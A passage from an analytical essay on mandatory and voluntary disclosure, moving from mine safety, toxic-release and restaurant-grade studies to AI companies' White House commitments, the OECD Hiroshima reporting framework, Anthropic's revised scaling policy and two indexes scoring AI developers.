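The agency's website listed records by mine, so investors who wanted a company's full record first had to work out which mines it owned. The operator named on the website was often a subsidiary or a joint venture. The Jim Bridger mine in Wyoming, for instance, belonged to a company that was two-thirds owned by PacifiCorp. PacifiCorp in turn belonged to an energy group that belonged to Berkshire Hathaway. After 2010, parent companies had to compile the records of their mines and publish them under their own names.

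SEC filings also had different readers from the agency's website. Analysts, fund managers and financial journalists routinely read the filings, which Christensen and colleagues call "the billboards of the financial community". Senior executives read them too, because they have to certify the reports every quarter. The reports now included a table of safety violations, which an executive might never have looked up on the agency's website.

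Share prices give some support to this explanation. Before the law, they barely moved in the five days after the agency issued an imminent danger order. Once the law required companies to announce these orders as well, prices fell by an average of 0.7% over the same window. Mutual funds also cut their holdings more when the company announced an order than when it appeared only on the website.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence on injuries. The price falls barely pass the loosest conventional test of statistical significance, and 114 of the 151 companies never had to announce an imminent danger order. Funds that advertise themselves as socially responsible reacted most strongly, but on average they held only about 0.3% of a company's shares. Managers may have acted because they feared a price fall or were ashamed of the table, and the study cannot separate these motives. Its authors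 warn that the result may not carry over to private firms, which have no share price to protect. Glaeser and Guay (2017), in *Identification and generalizability in accounting research*, also ask how far the result helps to predict where and when a required filing will spread information more widely.

San Francisco provides a second test of showing existing data in a new place. The city already gave restaurants hygiene scores, and the review site Yelp later began to display them. According to *Digitizing Disclosure*, signs that users intended to buy from low-scoring restaurants then fell by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. A prominent warning on the pages of the worst restaurants reduced these signs by a further 9%. Restaurants that received a warning were also less likely to get a second one, which suggests that some of them improved their hygiene.

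### Toxic releases and the problem of self-reported figures

The Toxics Release Inventory is an American register of chemical pollution that Congress created in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Each year, manufacturing plants that release more than a set amount of a listed chemical must report how much they released, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures. Unlike the mine records, this information was new to the public when the first data came out in June 1989.

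Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, found that newspapers were more likely to write about companies that reported higher toxic releases. On the day the figures came out, shares in the reporting companies also fell by more than wider market movements would explain, losing an average of $4.1 million per company.

Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information As Regulation*, then followed the companies whose shares had fallen furthest that day and found that they went on to reduce their reported emissions more than others in their industries. These companies may have been responding to punishment by investors. But they may also have been the companies with unusually bad figures, which tend to improve the next time anyway.

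Many people credit the inventory with much more than this. Reported emissions fell by about 40% between 1988 and 1999, and the EPA has said that publication led industry to act. In *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, Bui used plant-level data on oil refineries in different states to question whether publication caused the fall. Ordinary pollution rules also became stricter in those years, and a refinery that installs equipment to meet them may release fewer toxic chemicals as a side effect. The inventory covered the whole country from the start, so researchers have no comparison group like the mines that the Dodd-Frank rule didn't cover.

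Emissions may also have fallen less than the plants themselves reported. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared reported air emissions with readings from the EPA's pollution monitors and found that large reported drops did not always come with similar drops in the readings. This does not prove false reporting, because monitors also pick up pollution from sources outside the inventory.

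They therefore added a test that uses only the first digit of each number. In many sets of real measurements, about 30% of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9, a pattern known as Benford's law. Numbers that people make up or adjust often depart from it. The plants' own figures should have followed the pattern where the monitor readings did, but those for lead and nitric acid did not. Later tests of the inventory's figures have found no sign of widespread manipulation, so the problem may be limited to certain chemicals. The discrepancy still weakens Konar and Cohen's result, because the improvement they found was in figures that the companies had reported themselves.

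### Restaurant grades and a result that did not last

In January 1998 Los Angeles County began grading restaurants on hygiene, and restaurants in most of the county soon had to show an A, B or C at the door. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie's 2003 study of the grades became a standard example of successful disclosure. Inspection scores rose by about 5%. Customers, who had not responded to hygiene scores before, now spent more at restaurants with an A. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20% compared with the rest of California.

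Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world went on to adopt restaurant grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that officials or commentators cited the finding that illness fell in Los Angeles in 61% of the policy debates it identified. The researchers came to re-examine that finding while designing a randomised trial of grades for Seattle and the surrounding county, when they noticed that hospital admissions there varied far too much to show even a 20% effect. They went back to the Los Angeles data to find out why an effect had been detectable there.

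Jin and Leslie used hospital admissions from 1995 to 1999. With data from 1983 to 2009, Ho and colleagues found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California just before restaurant grading began. Investigators traced much of it to a single large egg ranch. Egg producers tightened their safety practices, and illness fell across the region. Northern California, which made up a large part of the comparison group, had no such outbreak and therefore no such fall.

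Neighbouring Orange County did not grade its restaurants. In 1994, Orange County and Los Angeles each reported about 25 cases of salmonella per 100,000 people. In 1998, the year Los Angeles introduced grades, the rate fell by 41% in Orange County and by 20% in Los Angeles. In 1999, the rate was 11 in Orange County and 11.8 in Los Angeles.

Ho and colleagues then ran Jin and Leslie's statistical model as if the other Southern California counties had introduced grades in 1998. None had, yet the estimated effect was about the same size. They also found that the model assumed food-borne illness and other digestive illness would follow the same trend outside Los Angeles. When they removed that assumption, the estimated effect of grading disappeared.

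Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply. They confirmed that the fall in illness in Los Angeles was pronounced compared with central and northern California, but not statistically significant compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that grading in Los Angeles might have improved hygiene in nearby counties too, which is plausible because a restaurant chain could well apply one standard across a region. But illness in those counties began to fall before grading started in 1998, and the eggs explain the timing much better.

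So the 20% figure should no longer count as evidence that disclosure works, though restaurant grades may still have an effect. Ho and colleagues wrote in an earlier version of their reanalysis that better-designed comparisons would miss even a substantial effect, because a few outbreaks account for most of the hospital cases. They also did not challenge the findings on inspection scores and customers.

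Once inspectors knew that diners would see the grades, more inspection scores landed just above the cutoff for a better grade. Some of the apparent improvement in hygiene may therefore reflect more generous scoring.

*Incomplete Disclosure* found that where grading is voluntary, some of the best restaurants with an A did not post it, while weaker A restaurants and stronger B restaurants posted theirs. This contradicts the unravelling argument, which predicts that every restaurant but the worst will post its grade. The most likely explanation is that restaurants with excellent reputations think advertising a hygiene grade would make them look ordinary. A diner who treats every missing grade as a bad one would therefore avoid some of the cleanest restaurants.

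### A public audit of face analysis

The closest early parallel in AI is Gender Shades, an audit published in 2018. It tested three commercial products that guessed a person's gender from a photograph, and it named the companies behind them: IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++. All three products made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, retested the products to see whether naming the companies had made a difference. All three companies had released new versions within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The retest also included Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named. Error rates for darker-skinned women were 31.4% for Amazon and 22.5% for Kairos, and both had much higher overall error rates than the named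 companies.

This doesn't prove that named companies improved more than unnamed ones, though people often cite it as proof. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in the first round, so they may have improved just as fast from a worse start. The second audit also used the same set of photographs as the first, so the named companies knew what kind of picture to work on. Still, three companies fixed a specific fault within months of its publication, and outsiders, not the companies, had chosen what to measure.

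### What the cases have in common

No researcher has varied the features of these disclosures one at a time, so any list of what makes disclosure work is partly guesswork. Four conditions fit the evidence reasonably well.

Readers need a standard measure that is applied consistently. Mine owners had to report the same legally defined categories of violation for every mine. Restaurant grades also use common labels, but *Fudging the Nudge*, Daniel Ho's study of more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, found that New York's inspectors differed so much that the grades there were unreliable.

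The disclosure also has to name a company that readers recognise. The mine records had named operators for ten years, but the improvement came after the parent companies' names appeared beside them. An industry average for face-analysis errors would have given IBM much less reason to act quickly.

Disclosure changes behaviour only if some readers can penalise a bad result. Investors and diners can take their money elsewhere. Households cannot switch to another water company, but they can complain to the people who run or regulate it, and that may be enough. *The impacts of the "right to know"* followed 517 water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. It found that the larger utilities, which had to mail a yearly quality report to every customer, cut their violations by 30% to 44%.

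Finally, someone outside the company has to be able to check the data. Federal inspectors visit every underground mine at least four times a year, so an owner who wants fewer citations has to satisfy an inspector. A chemical plant that reported its own releases could lower the reported amount by changing an estimate.

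## Pledges to governments and to the public: the White House commitments, the G7 questionnaire and Anthropic's policy

No outside inspector has been responsible for checking whether AI companies keep their best-known safety promises. In 2023 companies made eight commitments to the White House, most of which did not require them to report back. Since 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, has published companies' answers to a common questionnaire without checking their accuracy. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote its own safety framework and can change it, as it did in February 2026 when it dropped a promise to pause.

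### Eight commitments and no reporting format

Seven companies signed the White House commitments in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more signed in September, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), share information about risks, reward outsiders who report flaws, and protect their model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. The companies also promised to label AI-generated sound and images, publish what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

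*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the July version of the commitments applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4 and every other model then released. The September version applied only to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. Read literally, the commitments required almost nothing of a company that never released a stronger model. Only the one on public reporting required a company to publish anything, and none set a minimum amount of red-teaming or research.

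To find out what the companies had done, the researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. The commitment on societal risks, for example, became four indicators: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances AI safety research, advances privacy and protects children. The researchers then looked for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had itself published by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator describes, and 0 otherwise.

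Two researchers scored all 480 combinations separately and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest. About half of the final scores are ones, so two people guessing would have agreed about half the time. The researchers did better than that, but the scores still depend a lot on interpretation. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments.

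The average score was 52% in the published version and 53% in an earlier one. OpenAI scored highest, at 83% (25 of 30 points), and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on model-weight security, where they averaged 17% and 11 of them scored zero.

The 17% average depends on Palantir's score. The text of the earlier version lists the company among those with zero, but a table in the same version gives it full marks. With the table's scores, the average is 23% and ten companies have zero. With either score for Palantir, most signatories had published no adequate evidence on weight security. Readers can spot the discrepancy because Wang and colleagues published every individual score.

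The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and those that signed that September averaged 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something before the scoring, so the researchers suspect that the early signatories' business practices fitted the commitments better. Signing early probably did little by itself. Six of the seven early signatories, and none of the later ones, belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of frontier models. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the September group's average. The high scorers are thus the large frontier developers, and the commitments suited them better than they suited companies that develop few models of their own.

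Some companies also received points for commitments that did not apply to their products. Anthropic received all four points for labelling audio and image output, although it made no audio or image models. Four points out of 30 is 13%, equal to Apple's total score.

### What a zero means

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show the company did nothing. The signatories had promised to run programmes for detecting insiders who might steal model weights, but they hadn't promised to disclose them, and a company may have good reason to keep quiet about its defences.

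The researchers reply that the companies made the commitments in public and have spoken in favour of transparency, so public evidence is a fair test. Each company can also raise its own score by publishing more. At least one company satisfied each indicator on the security of model weights, which suggests that the others could reveal more without helping thieves.

This is a good argument for asking companies for evidence, but it doesn't make missing evidence a sign of neglect. The 17% is safer to read as a measure of what companies disclose about security than of how secure they are. The study treats silence much as Grossman's buyer does, but describing its security in detail may harm a company.

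Rewards for reporting flaws are a better test, because a bounty that nobody has heard of brings in no reports. Yet eight of the 16 companies scored zero on this commitment too, and the average score was 34%. Salesforce, for instance, had a bounty programme but did not specify that it covered its AI systems. Here a company's silence probably does mean that it did not do what it promised, or did it so quietly that it was of little use.

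The scores can also be too high. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did something that had the opposite effect, because the White House had never defined what protecting children would involve. The scores also can't show whether a company acted because it had signed. For example, every company reported its models' capabilities, but companies selling a product would do that anyway.

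Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They also want governments to tailor commitments to each company or to its role in the supply chain, since it makes little sense to ask a company that develops few models for elaborate protection of model weights. Finally, they recommend public follow-up, such as a report six months after signing on what the company did about each commitment. That would help most with the ambiguous zeros, because a company would have to say whether it has an insider-threat programme or visibly decline to answer. The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary, though the Associated Press (2026) reported that it covers outside auditors.

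The researchers praise one existing practice, Anthropic's web page listing its commitments and the actions it has taken on each. They add that the page shows how Anthropic thinks its actions match its commitments, not whether it has met the researchers' standard or the White House's.

### A questionnaire that nobody marks

Reports on a fixed list of questions would fill part of this gap, and the Group of Seven (G7), a club of large advanced economies, has created such a list. In 2023, under the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), it adopted a code of conduct with 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. The OECD designed a reporting framework to monitor how companies apply the code, and launched it in February 2025. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the main outside analysis, describes 39 questions in seven sections, on subjects from risk evaluation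 and information security to the labelling of AI-generated content.

The first questions in the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* cover how an organisation classifies and identifies AI risks, and how it tests whether a system is ready to move beyond development. Others are yes-or-no questions, such as whether the organisation uses incident reports to help find risks. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* estimates that the form takes three to four hours to complete, which is not long for an account of how a large company manages AI risk.

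The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. There were 24 when Bogen and colleagues counted them, including nine from Japan and seven from the United States. Participants included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and a preparatory school in South Korea. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations that had helped develop the framework submitted a report.

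The answers are hard to compare, even though every organisation was asked the same questions. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practice, ten mixed it with details of specific models, and one concentrated on models. Eight wrote mainly as developers of AI and six as deployers, meaning organisations that use AI systems. In answer to the question on testing, one organisation might therefore describe how it checks a new model's safety before release, and another its routine approval of purchased software.

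Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025), in *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, interviewed staff at 11 of the first 19 organisations to fill in the OECD's form. Many interviewees found the purpose of some questions unclear and were unsure how much detail to give. Words such as "safety" and "quality" also meant different things in different reports.

About a third of the organisations linked heavily to other documents. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is ten pages long, begins its first answer with "Please see", and links repeatedly to Anthropic's page on its voluntary commitments. This saves the company from writing everything twice, but Anthropic can edit the page after submitting the report, and a reader who returns a year later may not find what the company was reporting in April 2025. Bogen and colleagues warn about this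 problem with links generally, and recommend that companies answer within the report even if they have to copy and paste.

The answers tend to be general. When asked whether they protect privacy, companies replied that they had privacy policies but said little about what was in them. They described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave error rates or test scores, and most did not clearly separate current practices from plans. This is partly because the questions cover whether an organisation does something but not how. However, Bogen and colleagues also found that some foundation model developers, who face heavy scrutiny and could have answered in more detail, gave vaguer answers and relied on documents they had already published.

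General questions also make companies look more alike than they are. According to the OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, all of the first 19 organisations reported several layers of safeguards against AI risks. A few months earlier, Wang's team had looked for published evidence of one safeguard, the protection of model weights, and found none that satisfied them at ten or eleven of 16 companies. The two groups of companies overlap only in part. But most of the contrast is probably because the questions differed, as almost any organisation can truthfully report several layers of safeguards and far fewer can point to a published programme against insider theft.

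### Attested but not checked

OECD staff confirm that an organisation is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that the links work, but the OECD states that they "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". The organisation must attest that its information is accurate to the best of its knowledge. The OECD may remove it from the public list if the information proves inaccurate or if the organisation acts inconsistently with its report.

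On paper, removal is a stronger penalty than any in the White House commitments. But someone outside the OECD would first have to discover the false statement, and many of the answers are too general to be false. The OECD displays the names and logos of organisations that report, but cautions that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance. Readers may give the logo more weight than that, as they may with a company's declared support for the TCFD's climate-reporting recommendations.

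Participants do not want outsiders to grade their answers. When Ema and colleagues showed a sample ranking to a meeting that included most of their interviewees, some objected strongly. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* explains the objection, which is that a ranking could penalise honesty and discourage companies from taking part. This concern has some merit, because a company that concealed its incidents would rise in a ranking that counted every admitted incident as a fault.

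Bogen and colleagues point out that companies with stronger practices have less reason to report if readers can't tell them from their peers, and that companies with gaps have reason to oppose anything that would reveal those gaps. Unravelling cannot start if readers can't rank a 10-page report against a 60-page one.

Use of the reports is also patchy. The staff whom Ema and colleagues interviewed had written for very different readers, including governments, business customers, the general public and their own colleagues. Many thought the exercise worthwhile because it made departments talk to each other, a benefit that doesn't depend on anyone outside the company reading the report. One interviewee thought shareholders and institutional investors could become a strong driving force if they came to value the reports. In the survey by Bogen and colleagues, which drew 110 responses from people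 in the AI field, about half knew of the framework but not in any detail.

On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched a second version, the *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, which responds to several of these complaints. Organisations can tick boxes, for example to show that they maintain an internal classification of AI risks. The form also marks which questions suit model developers, application developers and deployers. The OECD (2026) describes the result as "comparable information".

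Tick boxes make the answers easy to count, and separate questions for developers and deployers remove one source of confusion. But two companies can tick the same box even if one has a single page of headings and the other has a detailed system that its engineers use every day. Bogen and colleagues had also recommended quantitative measures and a record of which parts of a report an independent auditor had checked, and tick boxes provide neither.

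By the launch, more than 50 organisations had promised to report under the new version, according to the OECD (2026). The list includes Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, along with many small firms, which the OECD particularly wanted to attract. Anthropic and Google reported in 2025 but are not on the launch list, though they could still submit later. Reports that arrived by 1 September 2026 go into the OECD's next review.

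### A promise its author can rewrite

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was more specific than anything in the White House commitments. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic defined AI Safety Levels, which paired levels of dangerous capability with the safeguards each would require. If Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, it would pause development and deployment.

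That promise had a condition and a consequence, so outsiders knew Anthropic would be breaking it if a model reached the next level without the safeguards and the company carried on. But in practice they would have relied heavily on Anthropic to tell them that a model had reached that level and that the safeguards were inadequate.

Anthropic released version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version includes recommendations for the whole industry, a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" and regular "Risk Reports", with rules for redacting the reports and having outsiders review them. An appendix sets out commitments related to competitors.

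The argument for the change is that if one developer stops while its competitors carry on, the dangerous models will still arrive, perhaps from companies that took less care, and the developer that stopped will have less say in what happens next. A single company can recommend that the whole industry hold back, but it cannot commit other companies to doing so.

Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee, wrote a personal defence of the new version of the company's policy in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He expected the new version to upset people who had thought that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", as Ulysses had his sailors bind him so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Karnofsky replied that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned in the text that it might drop key commitments if other developers were not keeping similar ones.

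He is right that a company can revise its own policy, but in saying so he concedes much of the case against the change. A promise to pause matters most when rivals are close behind, because that is when a company has the most to lose by pausing. If the promise could lapse in that situation, the employees, customers and officials who took comfort from it were relying on something much weaker than they thought. Competition was also foreseeable, since Anthropic already had several rivals in 2023. The newsletter Transformer called its report on the new version *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). The change matters beyond Anthropic because, as GovAI notes, safety frameworks of this kind had served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

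One can still prefer the new version for its honesty. If Anthropic would not have paused while a rival was close behind, readers are better informed now than when the policy suggested it would. The old promise carried no fine and no enforceable contract, so only the prospect of embarrassment discouraged Anthropic from abandoning it, and in February 2026 the company decided it could accept that embarrassment. Other developers' promises to pause warrant the same skepticism unless they are backed by something stronger.

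The new condition is also harder to check. To judge whether Anthropic has a significant lead, an outsider would need to know about unreleased models at Anthropic and its competitors, whereas the old condition concerned only Anthropic's models and safeguards.

Anthropic has also been changing the policy faster. The changelog in a later edition lists four versions between September 2023 and May 2025, then five between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some of these revisions may be minor, and Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of most of the recent ones, so readers can see which words changed. That makes changes easier to trace than when a G7 report links to a web page that is later edited. But anyone who wants to hold Anthropic to its policy must first establish which version applied at the time, and a company can avoid breaking a promise by amending it before it falls due.

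Outsiders can check whether the Risk Reports appear when the policy requires them and how much Anthropic has redacted. The external reviews may be more useful than the old promise to pause, because a reviewer with enough access could contradict Anthropic's account of its own risks. But Anthropic wrote the policy's sections on how to select the reviewers, what access they get and what their reviews contain, and it can revise those sections too.

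## Outside scores of AI companies: two indexes compared

Anthropic can revise the rules under which outsiders review it, but not the rules of two public indexes that score AI companies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, measured how much 13 companies disclose about their main models. For the *AI Safety Index* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), a panel of experts graded nine companies on how well they manage the risks of AI. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from new technology.

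### A hundred yes-or-no questions

A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which companies build other products. The transparency index scores each company on 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, about its most important foundation model, with one point for each yes. Thirty-four indicators cover what went into the model, such as data, human labour and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and safeguards, and 36 cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules.

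Companies earn a point on one indicator by disclosing the capabilities they optimised for during post-training, the later stage of training in which a developer teaches a model to do particular tasks well. A company must list the abilities it deliberately trained for, such as writing code and using a web browser, and not just things the model happens to be good at. Seven of the 13 companies earned the point. In earlier editions, any clear description of several capabilities was enough, and Wan and colleagues concluded that this standard had sometimes rewarded useless statements, such as that a language model is capable of "text generation".

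In spring 2025 the researchers asked 23 companies to send a report covering all 100 indicators, and seven did. The researchers compiled reports themselves for six others they thought too important to leave out: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. They searched the companies' public documents and had an AI agent do the same search separately. On average, the agent found relevant information the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information they had found on eight. They combined the two sets of findings, but a zero in this index can still mean that both searches missed a disclosure.

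Two researchers then scored every indicator separately. They agreed on 89% of the 1,300 decisions, compared with 76% in the study of the White House commitments, probably because these indicators are more precise. Each company received its draft scores and had a week to respond. The responses raised the final scores by almost ten points on average, so a company that didn't respond probably scored lower than it would have if it had.

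IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, scored 72, and the Israeli developer AI21 Labs scored 66. Every other company scored between 14 and 46, with xAI and Midjourney at the bottom.

According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by members of the team, the whole industry is opaque about training data, training compute (the computing power used to build a model), how people use the models and how that use affects society. Companies earned 15% of the points for disclosing the size, make-up and availability of their training data. Ten of the 13 companies disclosed nothing about their energy use, carbon emissions or water use.

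Twelve companies published results from tests of what their models can do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. Wan and colleagues suggest that capability results help to sell a product, while reports of risks may invite lawsuits. The capability results are also hard to interpret, because no company adequately disclosed how far its test questions overlapped with its training data. Readers therefore can't tell how much of a good score comes from memorization.

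Some companies now say that they are withholding information. Anthropic gave the same sentence about proprietary information for 27 indicators. Google gave more specific reasons for some of its refusals, arguing, for example, that details of its training data could help attackers plant harmful material in it. A refusal earns no point, but it shows readers that the company has something to disclose, which removes the doubt that protects silent companies in Dye's model.

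### Did companies become less open?

The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 40.69 in December 2025. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) presents the fall from 58 to 40 as a decline in overall disclosure. Stanford HAI's headline makes the same claim, although the article's text mentions that the criteria had changed. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), published in October 2026 while the third edition was still current, also advises caution with the comparison.

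That advice is sound, because the researchers produced the three averages in three different ways. In 2023 they searched public documents themselves. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, they scored 14 developers on the same 100 indicators using reports the companies wrote, which could include previously unpublished information. The average company disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators, and Wan and colleagues attribute much of the 2024 rise to this. Companies did disclose more, but mainly because the researchers asked them about each indicator.

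In 2025 the researchers used both methods. The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and the six whose reports the researchers compiled averaged 25. A company's own report can disclose things a search would miss, such as how it organises its staff, but secretive companies may also be less willing to write one. To separate these explanations, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that a company can satisfy only by releasing something publicly, such as its model weights, which a search should find even if the company writes no report. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points out of six, and the others averaged 3.5. The report writers were therefore somewhat more open, but not twice as open, so much of the gap in total scores probably comes from the method.

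The indicators also changed. Only nine of the 100 stayed the same. Another 55 were new, and the researchers adapted the other 36 from old ones, often making them stricter.

The sample also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined the index in 2025 with an average of 21.5. The average for the nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions fell by only five or six points, from about 55 to 49. About two-thirds of the 17-point drop in the overall average therefore comes from scoring different companies, and the rest from the same companies facing a harder test.

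The averages also don't show how differently those nine companies' scores changed. IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer from 56 to 72. Amazon, Anthropic and Google each lost between two and six points, which the stricter indicators could easily explain. Meta fell from 60 to 31, Mistral from 55 to 18 and OpenAI from 49 to 35. The stricter indicators are unlikely to explain these larger falls, because all of the companies faced the same new ones.

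Companies also dropped specific disclosures. Meta had published a technical report for Llama 2 that set out which kinds of content the model should avoid, but it published no technical report for Llama 4. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. It had also explained in the GPT-4 system card how it detects and bans users who break its rules, but it disclosed far less about this in the o3 system card. Mistral's case is less clear, because its flagship model changed from open weights to closed, and because Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025.

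Six companies appear in all three editions. Between 2023 and 2025, AI21 Labs gained 41 points, Amazon 27, Anthropic 10 and Google 1, while OpenAI lost 13 and Meta lost 23. The six gained about 7 points on average. Meta and OpenAI were the most open of the six in 2023 and are now the least open. These scores are much stronger evidence about those two companies than about the industry as a whole.

### Grades from a panel of experts

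The AI Safety Index uses 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Existential safety covers a company's strategy and research for keeping control of much more capable AI. For the fourth edition, published in July 2026, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence up to 3 June from public documents, test results and a survey of the companies. The survey mostly covered topics with little public information, such as whistleblower protection and the use of new models inside the company before release. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered it.

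Seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the governance researcher Robert Trager, then read the evidence and graded each company in each domain. They decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual grades confidential.

The grades follow the American school system, in which an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a D+ for existential safety. The panel criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping promises to pause.

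Small changes in score can look large when converted to letter grades. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ in the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), to C, but its score fell only from 2.31 to 2.28. Meta's rise from 1.10 to 1.32 and xAI's fall from 1.17 to 0.65 are more substantial. These comparisons are more reliable than those in the transparency index because the institute kept 35 indicators from the previous edition and added only two, on major safety incidents and military use. However, both new indicators concern harm and may have lowered some grades.

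### Eight companies on both lists

Eight companies appear in both indexes. The third column of the table counts only the 17 transparency indicators on risks, safeguards built into the model, and monitoring after release. These indicators most closely match the subject of the safety index.

| Company | Transparency index, 2025 (out of 100) | Points on risks, safeguards and monitoring (out of 17) | AI Safety Index, summer 2026 (highest possible 4.3) |
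|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 11 | 2.66 (C+) |
| Google | 41 | 6 | 2.01 (C) |
| OpenAI | 35 | 12 | 2.28 (C) |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 2 | 0.47 (F) |
| Meta | 31 | 3 | 1.32 (D+) |
| Alibaba | 26 | 0 | 0.87 (D-) |
| Mistral | 18 | 4 | 0.33 (F) |
| xAI | 14 | 0 | 0.65 (F) |

One passage in the transparency paper gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but only the scores in the table fit the published average.

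The correlation between the two total scores is 0.84, well above the average of 0.54 between ESG rating agencies. This is less impressive than it sounds because it covers only eight companies and the evidence for the two indexes is about a year apart. The safety index also leaves out IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, the three most transparent companies. If a panel gave IBM a middling safety grade, the correlation would drop considerably.

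The two indexes disagree for the same three reasons that sustainability raters do: scope, measurement and weight. DeepSeek's results show the effect of scope. It ranks fourth of the eight companies on transparency, largely because it discloses its model's architecture, the hardware it used and how long training took. The safety index has no indicators for these, but it has a domain for safety frameworks, and DeepSeek has not published a framework.

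Google's scores show how results depend on what each index measures. Google earned one of the five transparency points on risks, while Anthropic and OpenAI earned three each, but the safety panel gave all three companies a C+ for risk assessment. The transparency index measures whether a company published its risk results when it released the model, and Google was late with the documents for Gemini 2.5. A year later, the safety panel was judging how good the testing was.

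Whistleblowing is another example. The transparency index has one indicator on it, which a company satisfies by disclosing a whistleblower protection policy. The safety index covers the policy's openness and quality, as well as the company's record of dealing with people who speak up. Meta's policy did reasonably well on the safety index, but according to the institute's report, Meta undermined the policy by enforcing an agreement that forbade criticism of the company.

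The transparency index weights every indicator equally, so disclosing how much water training used adds as much to a company's score as disclosing who tested the model before release. Wan and colleagues publish their scores in detail, so readers who disagree can choose their own weights. The third column of the table shows the ranking under a crude reweighting. Google drops from second place to third and DeepSeek from fourth to sixth, which brings both closer to their positions in the safety index. But Mistral rises to fourth, further from its last place in the safety index, so a difference in emphasis explains only part of the disagreement.

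Readers can't adjust the safety index in the same way, because the institute publishes the evidence but not how each expert weighed it. Some of the index's indicators also depend on views about policy. Companies get credit for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence and for how they engage with proposed safety regulation, so a developer that tests its models carefully but opposes new laws would lose marks for that opposition.

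### Points for paperwork

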